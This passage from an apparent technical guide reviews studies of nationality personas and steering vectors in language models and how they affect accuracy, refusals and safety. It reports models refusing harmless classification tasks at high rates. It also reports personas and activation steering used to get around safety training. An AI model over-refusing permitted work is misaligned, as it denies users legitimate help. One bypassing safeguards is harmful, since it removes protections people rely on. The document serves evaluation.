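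With Aya Expanse 8B, by contrast, the English instruction scored higher than steering (90.2 against 83.1). So steering's advantage in Llama came largely from that model's failure to follow a simple instruction. The benchmark used only one short wording in each language, and a clearer one might have fixed some of that failure.

Steering was also weak for languages in which Llama probably had little training text. It scored 16 for Maltese, 33 for Georgian and 50 for Swahili, whereas the English instruction scored 69, 80 and 84. Both methods failed for Tibetan. Steering is therefore best kept for models that ignore an instruction such as "answer in English", and for languages in which they perform well.

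None of this makes the content local. A model steered into German could still recommend the household recycling bin for empty bottles.

### Steering towards English for consistency

Lim and colleagues instead used steering to make a model answer in other languages as it does in English. For each language, they built a vector from 50 questions by subtracting the activation for the translated question from the activation for the English one, again at the last token. When a question was asked in Swahili, adding the Swahili vector moved the model's processing closer to what it would have been in English.

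The small versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 became more accurate, and their answers became more consistent with their English ones. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy peaked when the researchers multiplied the vector by 2 to 3. Steering in the opposite direction made the answers less accurate and less consistent, which is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, not just the disturbance to the model. On reading questions, the gains were largest in Latin-alphabet languages in which the model had done poorly.

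Larger models gained much less. On two of the three tests, Qwen 2.5 32B could become more consistent with English while its accuracy fell. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have less room to improve, or that a single added vector doesn't fit the more complicated structure of their activations.

All three tests used multiple-choice questions about reading, academic subjects and common sense, where the right answer is mostly the same everywhere. Each vector suited only one language and one kind of question. On questions about customs, the method would tend to spread American or British answers. It would make the Japanese answer to the pumpkin question more like the English one, which is the fault a persona is supposed to correct. Lim and colleagues warn that using English as the standard beyond reasoning tasks could reinforce cultural bias.

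A persona and a vector towards English therefore suit different questions. In principle, a developer could use the vector for school subjects and state the user's country for questions about daily life, but they would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of question apart.

### Side effects on other tasks

A vector affects every answer while it is switched on, including answers that have nothing to do with culture. Veselovsky and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on two general tests, using Gemma 2 9B with the vector at layer 25 and a strength of 2. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, accuracy fell from 68.8% to between 64.6% and 66.3%, depending on the country. On TruthfulQA, whose questions many people answer with a common misconception, it fell from 65.1% to between 53.7% and 57.3%.

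The losses on TruthfulQA were largest in categories such as superstitions, the paranormal and misinformation, and very small in health, economics and science. This may be because a vector meant to bring out local beliefs also brings out popular ones.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the American vector also lowered both scores, by 7.8 points on TruthfulQA and 3.7 on MMLU, although the questions were in English and the test is American. Some of the loss probably comes from a strong vector disrupting the model in general. Lowering the strength should reduce that loss, but it would also produce fewer local answers. The researchers didn't run these tests with "I live in Turkey" in the prompt, so the results don't show that steering does more damage than stating a country. Manev's comparison suggests that it might, since steering there disturbed ordinary facts more than the persona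 did.

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. Bas and Novak found that several undesirable tendencies were among the easiest behaviours to strengthen, and they warn that people with access to a model's activations can bypass its safety training. A vector for a country isn't designed to do this, but nobody can confirm that it is harmless by reading its values, so a developer should repeat the model's safety tests with the vector switched on.

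### What steering costs in practice

The main obstacle is access to the model's activations. Users of a commercial chatbot don't have this access, so only the company that runs it could offer steering. The studies above all steered open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Computing a vector takes only a few hundred example prompts or statements and no training. Finding the right layer and strength takes longer, and the best settings for one set of questions may not be the best for another. The competition team used practice questions to choose layer 26 of Qwen 2.5 72B, but layer 2 or 3, depending on the prompt, worked best on the competition's own questions. In *CLaS-Bench*, the best settings were layer 20 with a strength of 5 for Llama and layer 4 with a strength of 10 for Aya. A developer has to repeat the search for each new model, and probably for each language and type of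 task.

A steering vector adds no text to the prompt. A persona adds tokens to every request, from a few for "I live in Turkey" to several dozen for one as long as Manev's. For most uses, avoiding these tokens saves too little to justify the work of tuning a vector.

Another advantage of the persona is that anyone can read it, correct it and remove it from a single message. It is the better choice for factual questions and for users who want answers from a particular country. Steering makes most sense for a developer who runs an open model, needs a lot of varied text, such as stories for language learners, and finds that naming a country makes the results repetitive.

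Such a developer doesn't have to choose one or the other, since steering worked best in Khanuja and colleagues' study when the prompt also stated the country. A fair test would compare these conditions on new tasks, after the tuning is finished:

- no country and no vector
- the country stated, in several wordings
- the vector alone
- the country stated and the vector together
- the country stated and a random vector of the same length

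People from the country should judge at least some of the texts. Both studies of free writing used language models as judges, which may share the steered model's clichés about the country.

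## Checking accuracy on tasks the persona was not written for

Someone who sets up a chatbot to answer as a typical person from Bulgaria may also ask it to check a sum, fix some code or explain how vaccines work. The persona shouldn't affect these answers, but it stays in the system message. Manev found that the persona hardly changed answers to ordinary factual questions, but did not check whether those answers were right, so accuracy needs its own test.

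### The same questions under three conditions

The tester asks the same questions with no persona, with the intended persona and with an irrelevant one, and marks each answer right or wrong. The questions should resemble users' real requests and have the same right answer everywhere. To find such questions, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran five question sets through two classifiers and kept only the questions both judged objective. This removed about 1% of one trivia set but 19% of a biomedical set.

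Comparing total scores isn't enough, because a persona can spoil some answers and repair others. Suppose that on 500 questions, a Bulgarian persona turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by four percentage points, although 40 answers have changed. McNemar's test, which *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* used to compare answers with and without personas, considers only the questions whose result changed:

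χ² = (|spoiled − repaired| − 1)² / (spoiled + repaired)

In this example, the result is (20 − 1)² / 40, or about 9.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this loss is probably real. With only 100 questions and the same rates, six correct answers would become wrong and two wrong answers would become correct, giving an inconclusive 1.1. Detecting a loss of a few percentage points therefore takes several hundred questions.

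The irrelevant persona is a control here too. If a Norwegian persona causes as many wrong answers as the Bulgarian one, rewriting the details about Bulgaria won't help.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with a broader control, 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant", on seven models. Accuracy varied more between the personas than between the paraphrases, so sensitivity to wording alone doesn't explain the differences. Averaged over three question sets, the gap between the best and worst persona was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and 5 points for GPT-4.

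Everything except the persona should stay the same, including the format of the questions. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested 41 personas under 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. Question format affected the results most. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.4 points, but of the questions that a persona got right under at least one combination, it got only 47% right under all 48. Some of this inconsistency is chance, since the model has 48 opportunities to make a mistake, but it shows that average accuracy can be stable even when the answers to individual questions vary a lot.

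Testers should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones. In the Igbo study, GPT-OSS 20B returned nothing for 11,826 of 19,536 multiple-choice prompts, often because its hidden reasoning had used up the length limit. The researchers scored these as wrong, so it's unclear how much of the model's 8.5-point drop with personas came from worse answers.

### Expert personas and factual accuracy

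Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from professional roles. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 exam questions from MMLU. Across four families of open models, most roles made no significant difference compared with using no role, some lowered accuracy, and none significantly raised it. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over a role that didn't match.

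"You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer". This gives some indirect support for writing "The user lives in Bulgaria" instead of "You are Bulgarian", although none of the prompts named a country.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that earlier studies disagreed because the effect of a persona depends on the task. They tested six open models with 12 personas, eight of them experts such as a mathematician or a writer. Each persona had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

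One of their tests was MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part tasks in eight categories. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. With the long personas, scores rose in writing, role-play, data extraction (+0.65), science and engineering (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), but fell in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). In one example, the model with a writing persona added a subject line and a list of specific questions to an email, and the score rose from 7 to 9. In another, Mistral 7B without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it claimed that nine outcomes give a total below 3, when only one does.

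Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with format, tone and following the user's intent, which models learn late in training, but interfere with recalling facts. The evidence for individual categories is weak, however, because each has only ten tasks and the margins of error are often around half a point. Separate results for Qwen 2.5 7B show a gain of 0.20 for extraction and a loss of 0.85 for humanities. The science persona made the answers more structured, which the judge preferred, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it added no knowledge.

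The loss on MMLU is much better established, because that test has 14,042 questions. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest one, a label such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with the longest. Even with the short label, the model answered about 500 fewer questions correctly. Zhuang and colleagues found that longer personas did better than short ones, but only in subjects where a short one had done badly.

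The size of the loss varied greatly between models. These are percentages of correct answers on MMLU:

| Model | No persona | Persona matched to the subject | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

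Llama's drop of 22 points probably doesn't mean that it lost access to that much knowledge. On social science questions it scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues used the same "helpful assistant" persona for those questions and for a mixed group of other subjects, where Llama still scored 68.0%. They also compared the probabilities of the letters A to D instead of letting the models write their answers, and a persona might disturb those probabilities without affecting what the model would write in a chat.

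Part of the loss may also come from removing the model's default system message. The condition without a persona kept this message if the model had one. When the researchers replaced Llama's default with an empty message, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. Adding the persona to the existing system message is therefore worth trying first, before replacing the message. For Llama, a persona did less harm and more good in the system message than in the user message. For Qwen and Mixtral, its position hardly mattered.

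Other recent work is more favourable to expert roles. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. But adding an irrelevant detail, such as "Your name is Yumi" or "Your favorite color is green", could lower accuracy by almost 30 points.

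That figure is a worst case. For each task, the researchers reported the worst result from 12 names or six colours, which will look bad partly by chance. A separate analysis of all the results still found that names and colours reduced accuracy on average. Larger models were not significantly more robust.

Newer work has thus not overturned Zheng and colleagues' main conclusion that a persona does not reliably raise factual accuracy. It also shows that the effect depends on the task and the model, and that even a harmless-looking detail can lower accuracy.

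### How much of this applies to language personas

None of these studies measured how "You are a native Bulgarian speaker" affects accuracy on arithmetic or science questions, so applying their results to language personas is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. In Hu and colleagues' study, the 12 personas together lowered accuracy about as much as the matching ones did, so much of the loss seems to come from using any persona at all.

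Studies of personas closer to nationality don't settle whether a nationality persona affects accuracy. Luz de Araujo and Roth included racial groups and people named with their country, such as "Fatima from Arabia". On average over the seven models, none of their 162 personas ranked above having no persona on MMLU as a whole. Guerra-Solano and Li tested six racial and ethnic personas, such as "an African person", on questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. Results with these personas were about as unstable as with other kinds of persona, but unstable results are not necessarily less accurate.

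*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested the effect of nationality without personas by putting names from seven nationality groups into logic questions. In 23 of 29 models, no group's names changed accuracy by more than 4.7 points compared with using the letters X and Y. DeepSeek-R1 7B was the clear exception, scoring 13 to 34 points lower with names. Its scores differed between nationality groups mostly because it refused to answer at different rates, from 46% with Indian names to 87% with Japanese names.

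Regional personas don't reliably improve accuracy, even on questions about the region. The Igbo study used ten personas, such as a professor or a married woman, from two Nigerian states. On multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture, the personas raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 1.6 points on average and changed GPT-OSS 120B's by 0.3. They lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages.

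The wording of a demographic persona can change the results too. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of giving five open models a race and gender. The instruction could be "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a short interview in which the persona has already stated her race and gender. The prompts also conveyed identity in different ways, for example with a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of a label.

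Interviews and surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions. On American survey questions, the interview also brought the best model's answers somewhat closer to real people's. The study measured stereotypes and opinions in English, not accuracy, so it gives no reason to expect that an interview would keep a model's arithmetic accurate.

It also found that OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when told "You are a Hispanic woman" or given a similar label. With the interview format, OLMo wrote all of them in English, but the non-English share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8% to 13%. In an accuracy test, an automatic marking program that expects English could count a correct answer in Spanish as wrong, so the tester should record the language of each answer.

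Some persona wordings can amount to an instruction to answer less accurately. One of the nationality persona templates in *From Anger to Joy* (2025) includes the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That may suit a study of how people from different countries attribute emotions, but a user who wants correct answers should leave the instruction out.

### Turning the persona on only where it helps

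Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models to ignore the persona when it wasn't relevant. They also had models answer without a persona and then revise the answer with one. Both methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, less sensitive to irrelevant details, but tended to reduce accuracy in the smaller ones. An instruction such as "Otherwise, give the correct answer" may therefore work only on large models.

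Routing removes the persona from some requests altogether. A program looks at each question and decides whether to use the persona. Hu and colleagues built a version called PRISM, which works as follows:

1. The model writes questions that should suit each of the 12 personas.
2. It answers each question with and without the persona.
3. It compares the two answers twice, in both orders. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
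4. The researchers train a small classifier, the gate, to predict from a question whether the persona would win.
5. They train an adapter on the winning answers, so that the model can produce similar ones without the persona text.

When a new question arrives, the gate uses the model's activations after the first layer to compute a score from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the gate switches the adapter on. Otherwise, the original model answers.

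For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, and accuracy stayed at 71.7%. Llama's and Mistral's MMLU scores were also unchanged. On MT-Bench, PRISM raised the average from 7.56 to 7.76 for Qwen, from 7.23 to 7.76 for Llama and from 8.74 to 8.99 for Mistral. Putting a matching persona in the prompt gave averages of 7.53, 7.46 and 7.16, respectively. For the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the gate sent at least 97% of questions to the original model, so PRISM changed little.

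Hu and colleagues tested PRISM only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For a language persona, the third step would need to change. A model biased towards American dinner times might reject the Bulgarian answer, which would train the gate to switch the persona off where a user in Bulgaria needs it. It would be safer to train the gate on questions that people have labelled by whether the answer depends on the country.

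A router for a language persona has an easier task than the one Zheng and colleagues tested, since it only has to detect whether a question depends on the country. Choosing the best of their 162 roles for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but their methods for predicting that role did little better than a random choice, and worse than random for Qwen. Their classifier did, however, identify the subject of a question correctly 78% of the time.

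A developer can also skip the gate and always generate both answers. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role prompts made Llama 3 worse on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets. Their method generates one answer with the role and one without, then uses a language model to pick the better one. This improved results on the 12 datasets, but it needs at least two answers and a comparison for every question. The model that picks must also be able to identify the right local answer.

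### Two mixes of traffic

Whether routing is worthwhile depends largely on how many questions concern local customs. In this invented example, a Bulgarian persona raises accuracy on such questions from 50% to 80%. It lowers accuracy on all other questions from 90% to 86%, the same four-point drop as in the McNemar example. A router turns the persona on for 90% of the questions about customs, but also for 5% of the others.

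A guide for people moving to Bulgaria might get 800 questions about customs in every 1,000, while a general assistant might get 100. The table shows the net change in correct answers per 1,000 questions, compared with using no persona:

| Service | Persona always on | Persona with router |
|---|---|---|
| Guide for newcomers (80% customs) | 240 − 8 = +232 | 216 − 0.4 = about +216 |
| General assistant (10% customs) | 30 − 36 = −6 | 27 − 1.8 = about +25 |

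For the guide, the persona should stay on, because the router misses more useful corrections than the number of errors it prevents. For the general assistant, an always-on persona does more harm than good, while routing keeps most of the benefit. With these numbers, an always-on persona is better than none when questions about customs make up more than about 12% of the total, and routing is better than an always-on persona when they make up less than about 56%.

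These thresholds give all errors equal weight. If a spoiled factual answer does five times as much harm as a wrong answer about customs, the guide's score falls to 240 − 40 = 200 with the persona always on and 216 − 2 = 214 with the router. Routing is then better for both services. A developer can replace the invented rates with results from the three-condition test, and should also measure the router's mistakes on real requests, since users don't sort their questions into customs and facts.

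## Checking refusals and other safety behaviour

A persona may also change which requests a model refuses. Manev's "safety" test doesn't cover this, because it measured only whether answers to ordinary factual questions stayed the same. A developer needs to find out three more things:

- whether the persona makes the model decline harmless requests, which is called false refusal
- whether it changes the model's willingness to state what people in a country think about contested subjects, such as homosexuality
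- whether it makes the model more likely to help with harmful requests, such as planning a fraud

A single refusal rate can hide all of these changes. Suppose a model receives 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Without a persona, it refuses 4 of the harmless ones and 98 of the harmful ones. With a persona, it refuses 10 of the harmless ones and 92 of the harmful ones. The overall refusal rate is 51% both times, although the persona has made the model less useful and less safe.

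A high refusal rate for harmful requests does not show that a model can tell them apart from harmless ones. *PowerBench* (2026) gave 24 models requests that would shift power from one party to another, along with control requests. Models that often refused one kind of request tended to refuse the other kinds too, including the controls.

### False refusals of harmless requests

Early evidence suggested that refusals under personas were rather arbitrary. In their 2024 study of 162 personas, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts when told "You are a black person" but only 3.00% with "african-american person". On attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused to answer as a "homosexual person" three times as often as it refused to answer as a "gay person". In one version of Mistral 7B, refusal rates varied more within every category of persona, including people identified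 by their country, than across 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant".

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the persona from other causes. They tested 16 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. The tasks are harmless, so any refusal is a false refusal. They used 15 personas, which specified a gender, race, religion or disability, and nine wordings of the prompt. Running every combination would have taken too long, so they drew personas and wordings at random for each text, which gave 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task.

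When given personas, the models refused 1.37% of the prompts about logic, 5.64% of those about politeness and 14.68% of those about offensiveness. The last figure depends heavily on two old models, Llama 2 7B (76.5%) and Llama 2 13B (87.4%). The other 14 models averaged 5.1%, and half of the 16 models refused about 2% or less.

The researchers also ran the offensiveness task without personas and reported large increases for five models. In this table, the rates without a persona come from subtracting those increases:

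| Model | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Together, these five increases add only 3.8 points to the average over 16 models, so most of the 14.68% probably comes from models that refuse this task anyway. But for Qwen 1.5 32B and the two Gemma models, the persona seems to have caused nearly all the refusals.

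Refusal rates also differed between groups. Averaged over models and tasks, they were highest for the Black (14.7%) and white (12.3%) personas, followed by the transgender and Muslim personas at about 8%. They were lowest for the man (4.3%) and the able-bodied person (4.2%). The Llama and Gemma 2 models refused most often for the two racial personas, while Qwen 1.5 32B refused most often for the non-binary and transgender ones.

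Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, and Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. Gemma's second generation, however, refused more than its first. In a statistical comparison, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas.

Their own estimate may also be too high. Some of their prompts asked "Would a [persona] classify" the text in a certain way, and their program counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, even though the model could have been answering the question. The wording of these prompts is also closer to observer framing than to an instruction to be someone, so the results may not carry over to "You are a Bulgarian".

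Refusal rates depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely. These prompts made up about a third of the total but accounted for nearly all of its refusals. A test that forces the model to pick a label can therefore miss most of the refusals that chatbot users would see.

None of those 15 personas was a nationality, but *From Anger to Joy* gave four models 110 nationality personas and asked which emotion they would feel in everyday situations. GPT-4o-mini never refused, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B hardly ever did. Llama 3.2 3B refused 3.3% to 6.0% of the time, depending on the region. Its rates for individual nationalities varied more, with 5.2% for a German persona, 14.8% for a Saudi one and 27.1% for a North Korean one. As a North Korean, it even refused to name the emotion it would feel on "Getting into a crowded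 bus".

The same Llama model refused at most 0.1% of prompts in any of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' tasks. The difference could come from the nationalities, the questions or the stronger wording, which told the model to take on the person's identity. A model that passes one test of false refusals can fail another, so developers have to test the persona they plan to use on the kinds of requests users will make.

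### Stating contested values

A persona unrelated to a country can still change what a model reports about that country's norms. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, asked four models whether behaviour in short stories was socially acceptable in a named country. The right answer doesn't depend on who is answering, yet GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 58.0% without a persona, 58.7% when answering as an upper-class person and 50.7% as a physically disabled person. The study didn't measure refusals.

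Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, examined both answers and refusals. The results here come from the October 2026 version of the study; an earlier version was titled *The Alignment Veto*. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of people in each country. They classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, on subjects such as the acceptance of homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

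The questions came in three framings, each in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. The neutral framing mentioned no identity. The persona framing began "Imagine you are" and gave a nationality. The observer framing asked how an average person of that nationality would respond.

With the neutral framing in English, the models refused 21.8% of the sensitive questions. These are the rates for the other two:

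| Framing | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 24.1% | 16.2% |
| Observer | 17.6% | 16.4% |

In English, a model was slightly more likely to refuse when told to be a Jordanian than when the prompt didn't mention Jordan, and less likely to refuse when asked about the average Jordanian. This is probably because answering as a Jordanian makes the opinion sound like the model's own, whereas answering about the average Jordanian means reporting someone else's.

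The true refusal rates are probably lower. A language model decided which replies were refusals, and when three people checked 500 replies it had labelled as refusals, they found that 27% contained an answer. Some replies said that the model had no survey data but would guess 3. Others dropped the persona and answered as an AI, which the labelling model tended to count as a refusal even when a number followed. That mistake can only happen when the prompt assigns a persona, so it may have inflated the persona's refusal rate in particular.

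#### What observer framing gains and loses

To measure accuracy, Zahraei and colleagues compared the model's answer with the average answer in the survey:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

If people in a country average 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, its accuracy is 1 − 1.1/3, or about 0.63.

On the sensitive questions, the persona raised accuracy by 0.031 over the neutral framing, and observer framing raised it by 0.081, or 2.6 times as much. The neutral framing was bound to do worse because it didn't name the country. Observer framing beat the persona by 0.05, or 0.15 of a point on a four-point scale, so its advantage is real but smaller than the ratio makes it seem.

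Zahraei and colleagues found that on benign questions, such as how important family is, persona framing raised accuracy by 0.084 and observer framing raised it by 0.115. These figures only partly support their claim that the choice between the two barely matters on less sensitive questions. Observer framing may therefore also help for reasons unrelated to refusals.

Observer framing brought the models closer to the average opinion in a country but further from the full range of opinions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and the survey answers rose from 0.435 with the persona to 0.451 with observer framing. If half of a country chooses 1 on a four-point scale and the other half chooses 4, a model that always answers 2 or 3 is close to the average of 2.5, but nobody in the country chose either answer.

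The researchers attribute this to a narrower spread in the models' answers. That explanation seems to apply mainly to the 788 moderately sensitive questions out of 864. On those, the entropy of the models' answer probabilities was lower with observer framing than with the persona (0.82 against 0.87 bits). On the 29 most sensitive questions, it was higher (0.77 against 0.70 bits). Observer framing suits someone who wants to know what people in Jordan typically think, but someone simulating a varied group of Jordanians should first compare both framings with real survey answers.

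#### Knowledge that is present but withheld

A model that refuses a question about values may lack an answer, or it may have been trained not to give one. Zahraei and colleagues argue that models often withhold answers to the sensitive questions. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the answer options just before it began to write. From these they could calculate an expected answer and compare it with the survey average. For example, if the probabilities for options 1 to 4 were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the expected answer would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.0.

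These unstated answers had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave to sensitive questions. The unstated answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with safety or preference training. The training history of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, also suggests that this training did not erase what the model knew. Under a persona in English, its refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7% over three stages of training, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67. Accuracy should have fallen if the model had lost that knowledge.

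There is fairly good evidence that models often have a usable answer when they refuse. But the advantage of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. It also disappeared when the researchers widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, although the full distributions of the unstated answers remained somewhat closer to the survey. The unstated answers matched the named country only slightly better than they matched other countries. They may reflect roughly what people in the region think, rather than how Jordanians differ from Moroccans.

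The researchers class 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as cases of withheld knowledge. On 9 others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered wrongly rather than refusing, and changing the framing can't supply knowledge they lack. The remaining 9 caused few problems.

A test that scores only the answers a model gives would miss its refusals. Of the 16 countries, Palestine had both the highest accuracy on sensitive questions (0.73) and the highest refusal rate (35%). But high accuracy on sensitive questions doesn't have to come with extra refusals. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all the models on these questions and refused them hardly more often than benign ones.

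Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether a model should state such values. Reporting that most people in a country reject homosexuality is different from arguing that they are right. Observer framing makes that difference clear, whereas a persona can blur it.

#### Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish

Switching from English to the local language lowered accuracy by 0.05 on average, and nearly all the models did worse. The average apparently gives the three languages equal weight, although Arabic covers 14 of the 16 countries. For Arabic alone, the drop was 0.016 with the persona and 0.033 with observer framing. The drops for Persian and Turkish were between 0.036 and 0.092. The researchers can't tell whether the models understood the culture less well in these languages or understood the languages themselves less well.

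They also report that refusals fell with the persona and rose with observer framing. Their averages for the sensitive questions confirm only the fall. Refusals dropped by about 8 points in the local language with the persona, but they also fell by about 1 point with observer framing. It is safer to conclude that the two framings differ a good deal in English and hardly at all in the local languages.

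Using Arabic also made the answers for different countries more alike, as the earlier version of the study had found, even though the prompt named the country. The standard deviation between the Arabic-speaking countries fell by 15.7% with the persona and by 33.5% with observer framing. Inside three models, the researchers found features that activated for Arabic text whatever the country, and these were much more distinct than any feature for a single country. The effect was weaker in ALLaM 7B, a model built for Arabic, than in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who serves both Iraq and Morocco in Arabic should therefore check that the answers differ where they need to.

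### The default assistant in other languages

Safety training mostly teaches a model to behave well as an assistant, so it matters how far a persona moves the model away from that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in English in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and without any role. They then subtracted the average activation for full role-play from the average for the default assistant, as with a steering vector. A model's position along the resulting direction shows whether it is behaving more like the default assistant or a character.

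Roles such as consultant and reviewer lay near the assistant end, and roles such as bard and ghost lay near the other. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, and those further away gave them more often (position and rate correlated at 0.39 to 0.52). But distance alone doesn't make a role dangerous, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, which was about equally far from the assistant.

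Models also moved away from the assistant end without being given a role, especially in long conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. Coding and writing tasks kept them close to it. Lu and colleagues limited this movement by keeping activations along the assistant direction above a minimum. When prompts used a persona to get around safeguards, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering scores on ability tests.

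In November 2026, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris) repeated the measurement in 31 languages, mainly with Qwen3 32B. The cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish and averaged 0.74, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97, and two in Swahili had 0.89, so random variation explains little of the difference from English.

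The assistant direction generally resembled the English one less in languages with less text on the web. Chinese was the main exception, with a similarity of only 0.62. In languages with less text, the model's default state was also closer to the role-play end of the English direction. This matters because a model further from its default assistant behaviour is generally more likely to comply with harmful requests.

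Qwen3 32B played the role fully in 82% of its answers in the languages with the most text, but in only 38% in those with the least. This does not suggest that models are better at role-play in the languages with the least text. The assistant and the characters seem to be less distinct in those languages. For a persona prompt, that could mean weaker persona adherence as well as weaker safeguards, so a developer should measure both.

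Safeguards calibrated in English may not work as intended in other languages either. English was the only language in which the default assistant was above the minimum that Lu and colleagues set. In the other 30 languages, the same safeguard would alter the model's activations even during ordinary answers.

Yoo and colleagues used language models as judges and machine translations that no native speaker had checked. They found the same general trends in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though the trends were weaker in Llama. The link with the amount of text is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows how much safety training each language received.

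### Does a nationality persona weaken refusals of harmful requests?

There appears to be no direct test of whether asking a model to answer as a speaker of another language changes its refusals or other safety behaviour. The closest studies cover only parts of this question. Lu and colleagues tested roles on harmful requests, but the roles were characters and occupations rather than ordinary people from particular countries. Yoo and colleagues compared languages, not nationality personas. *PowerBench* varied the nationality of the user and of the person affected by the request, but didn't give the model a persona.

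*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) is perhaps the closest study. It examined how personas affect stereotypes, toxic language and refusals in prompts about social groups. Most personas lowered the refusal rate compared with the default in two Chinese models, Qwen and Ernie, and the effect was weaker in a third, Hunyuan. But the social group in the prompt was a dominant influence in every model, and the findings may not apply to other kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with fraud.

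The indirect evidence is mixed. A persona moves the model away from its default role, which could weaken its safeguards. However, the English persona in Zahraei and colleagues' study made models more cautious about sensitive questions, and the persona of a typical person from Bulgaria may be much closer to a helpful assistant than a demon persona is. Guessing the overall effect is of little use because it probably depends on the model and the language.

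The developer has to test whether a persona changes refusals and other safety behaviour. The same applies to a steering vector for a country and to a change of language without a persona. In Touchent's nuclear game, changing the language alone altered even the decision to launch.

### A minimal test set

A developer can start with these four groups of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What to record |
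|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous | 100 | Answered, refused or not understood |
| Questions about contested values, with survey results for the country | 30 | Refused or answered, and the distance from the survey |
| Harmful requests | 100 | Refused, helped or not understood |
| Long conversations with a distressed user | 10 | Whether the replies stay safe and refer to services in the right country |

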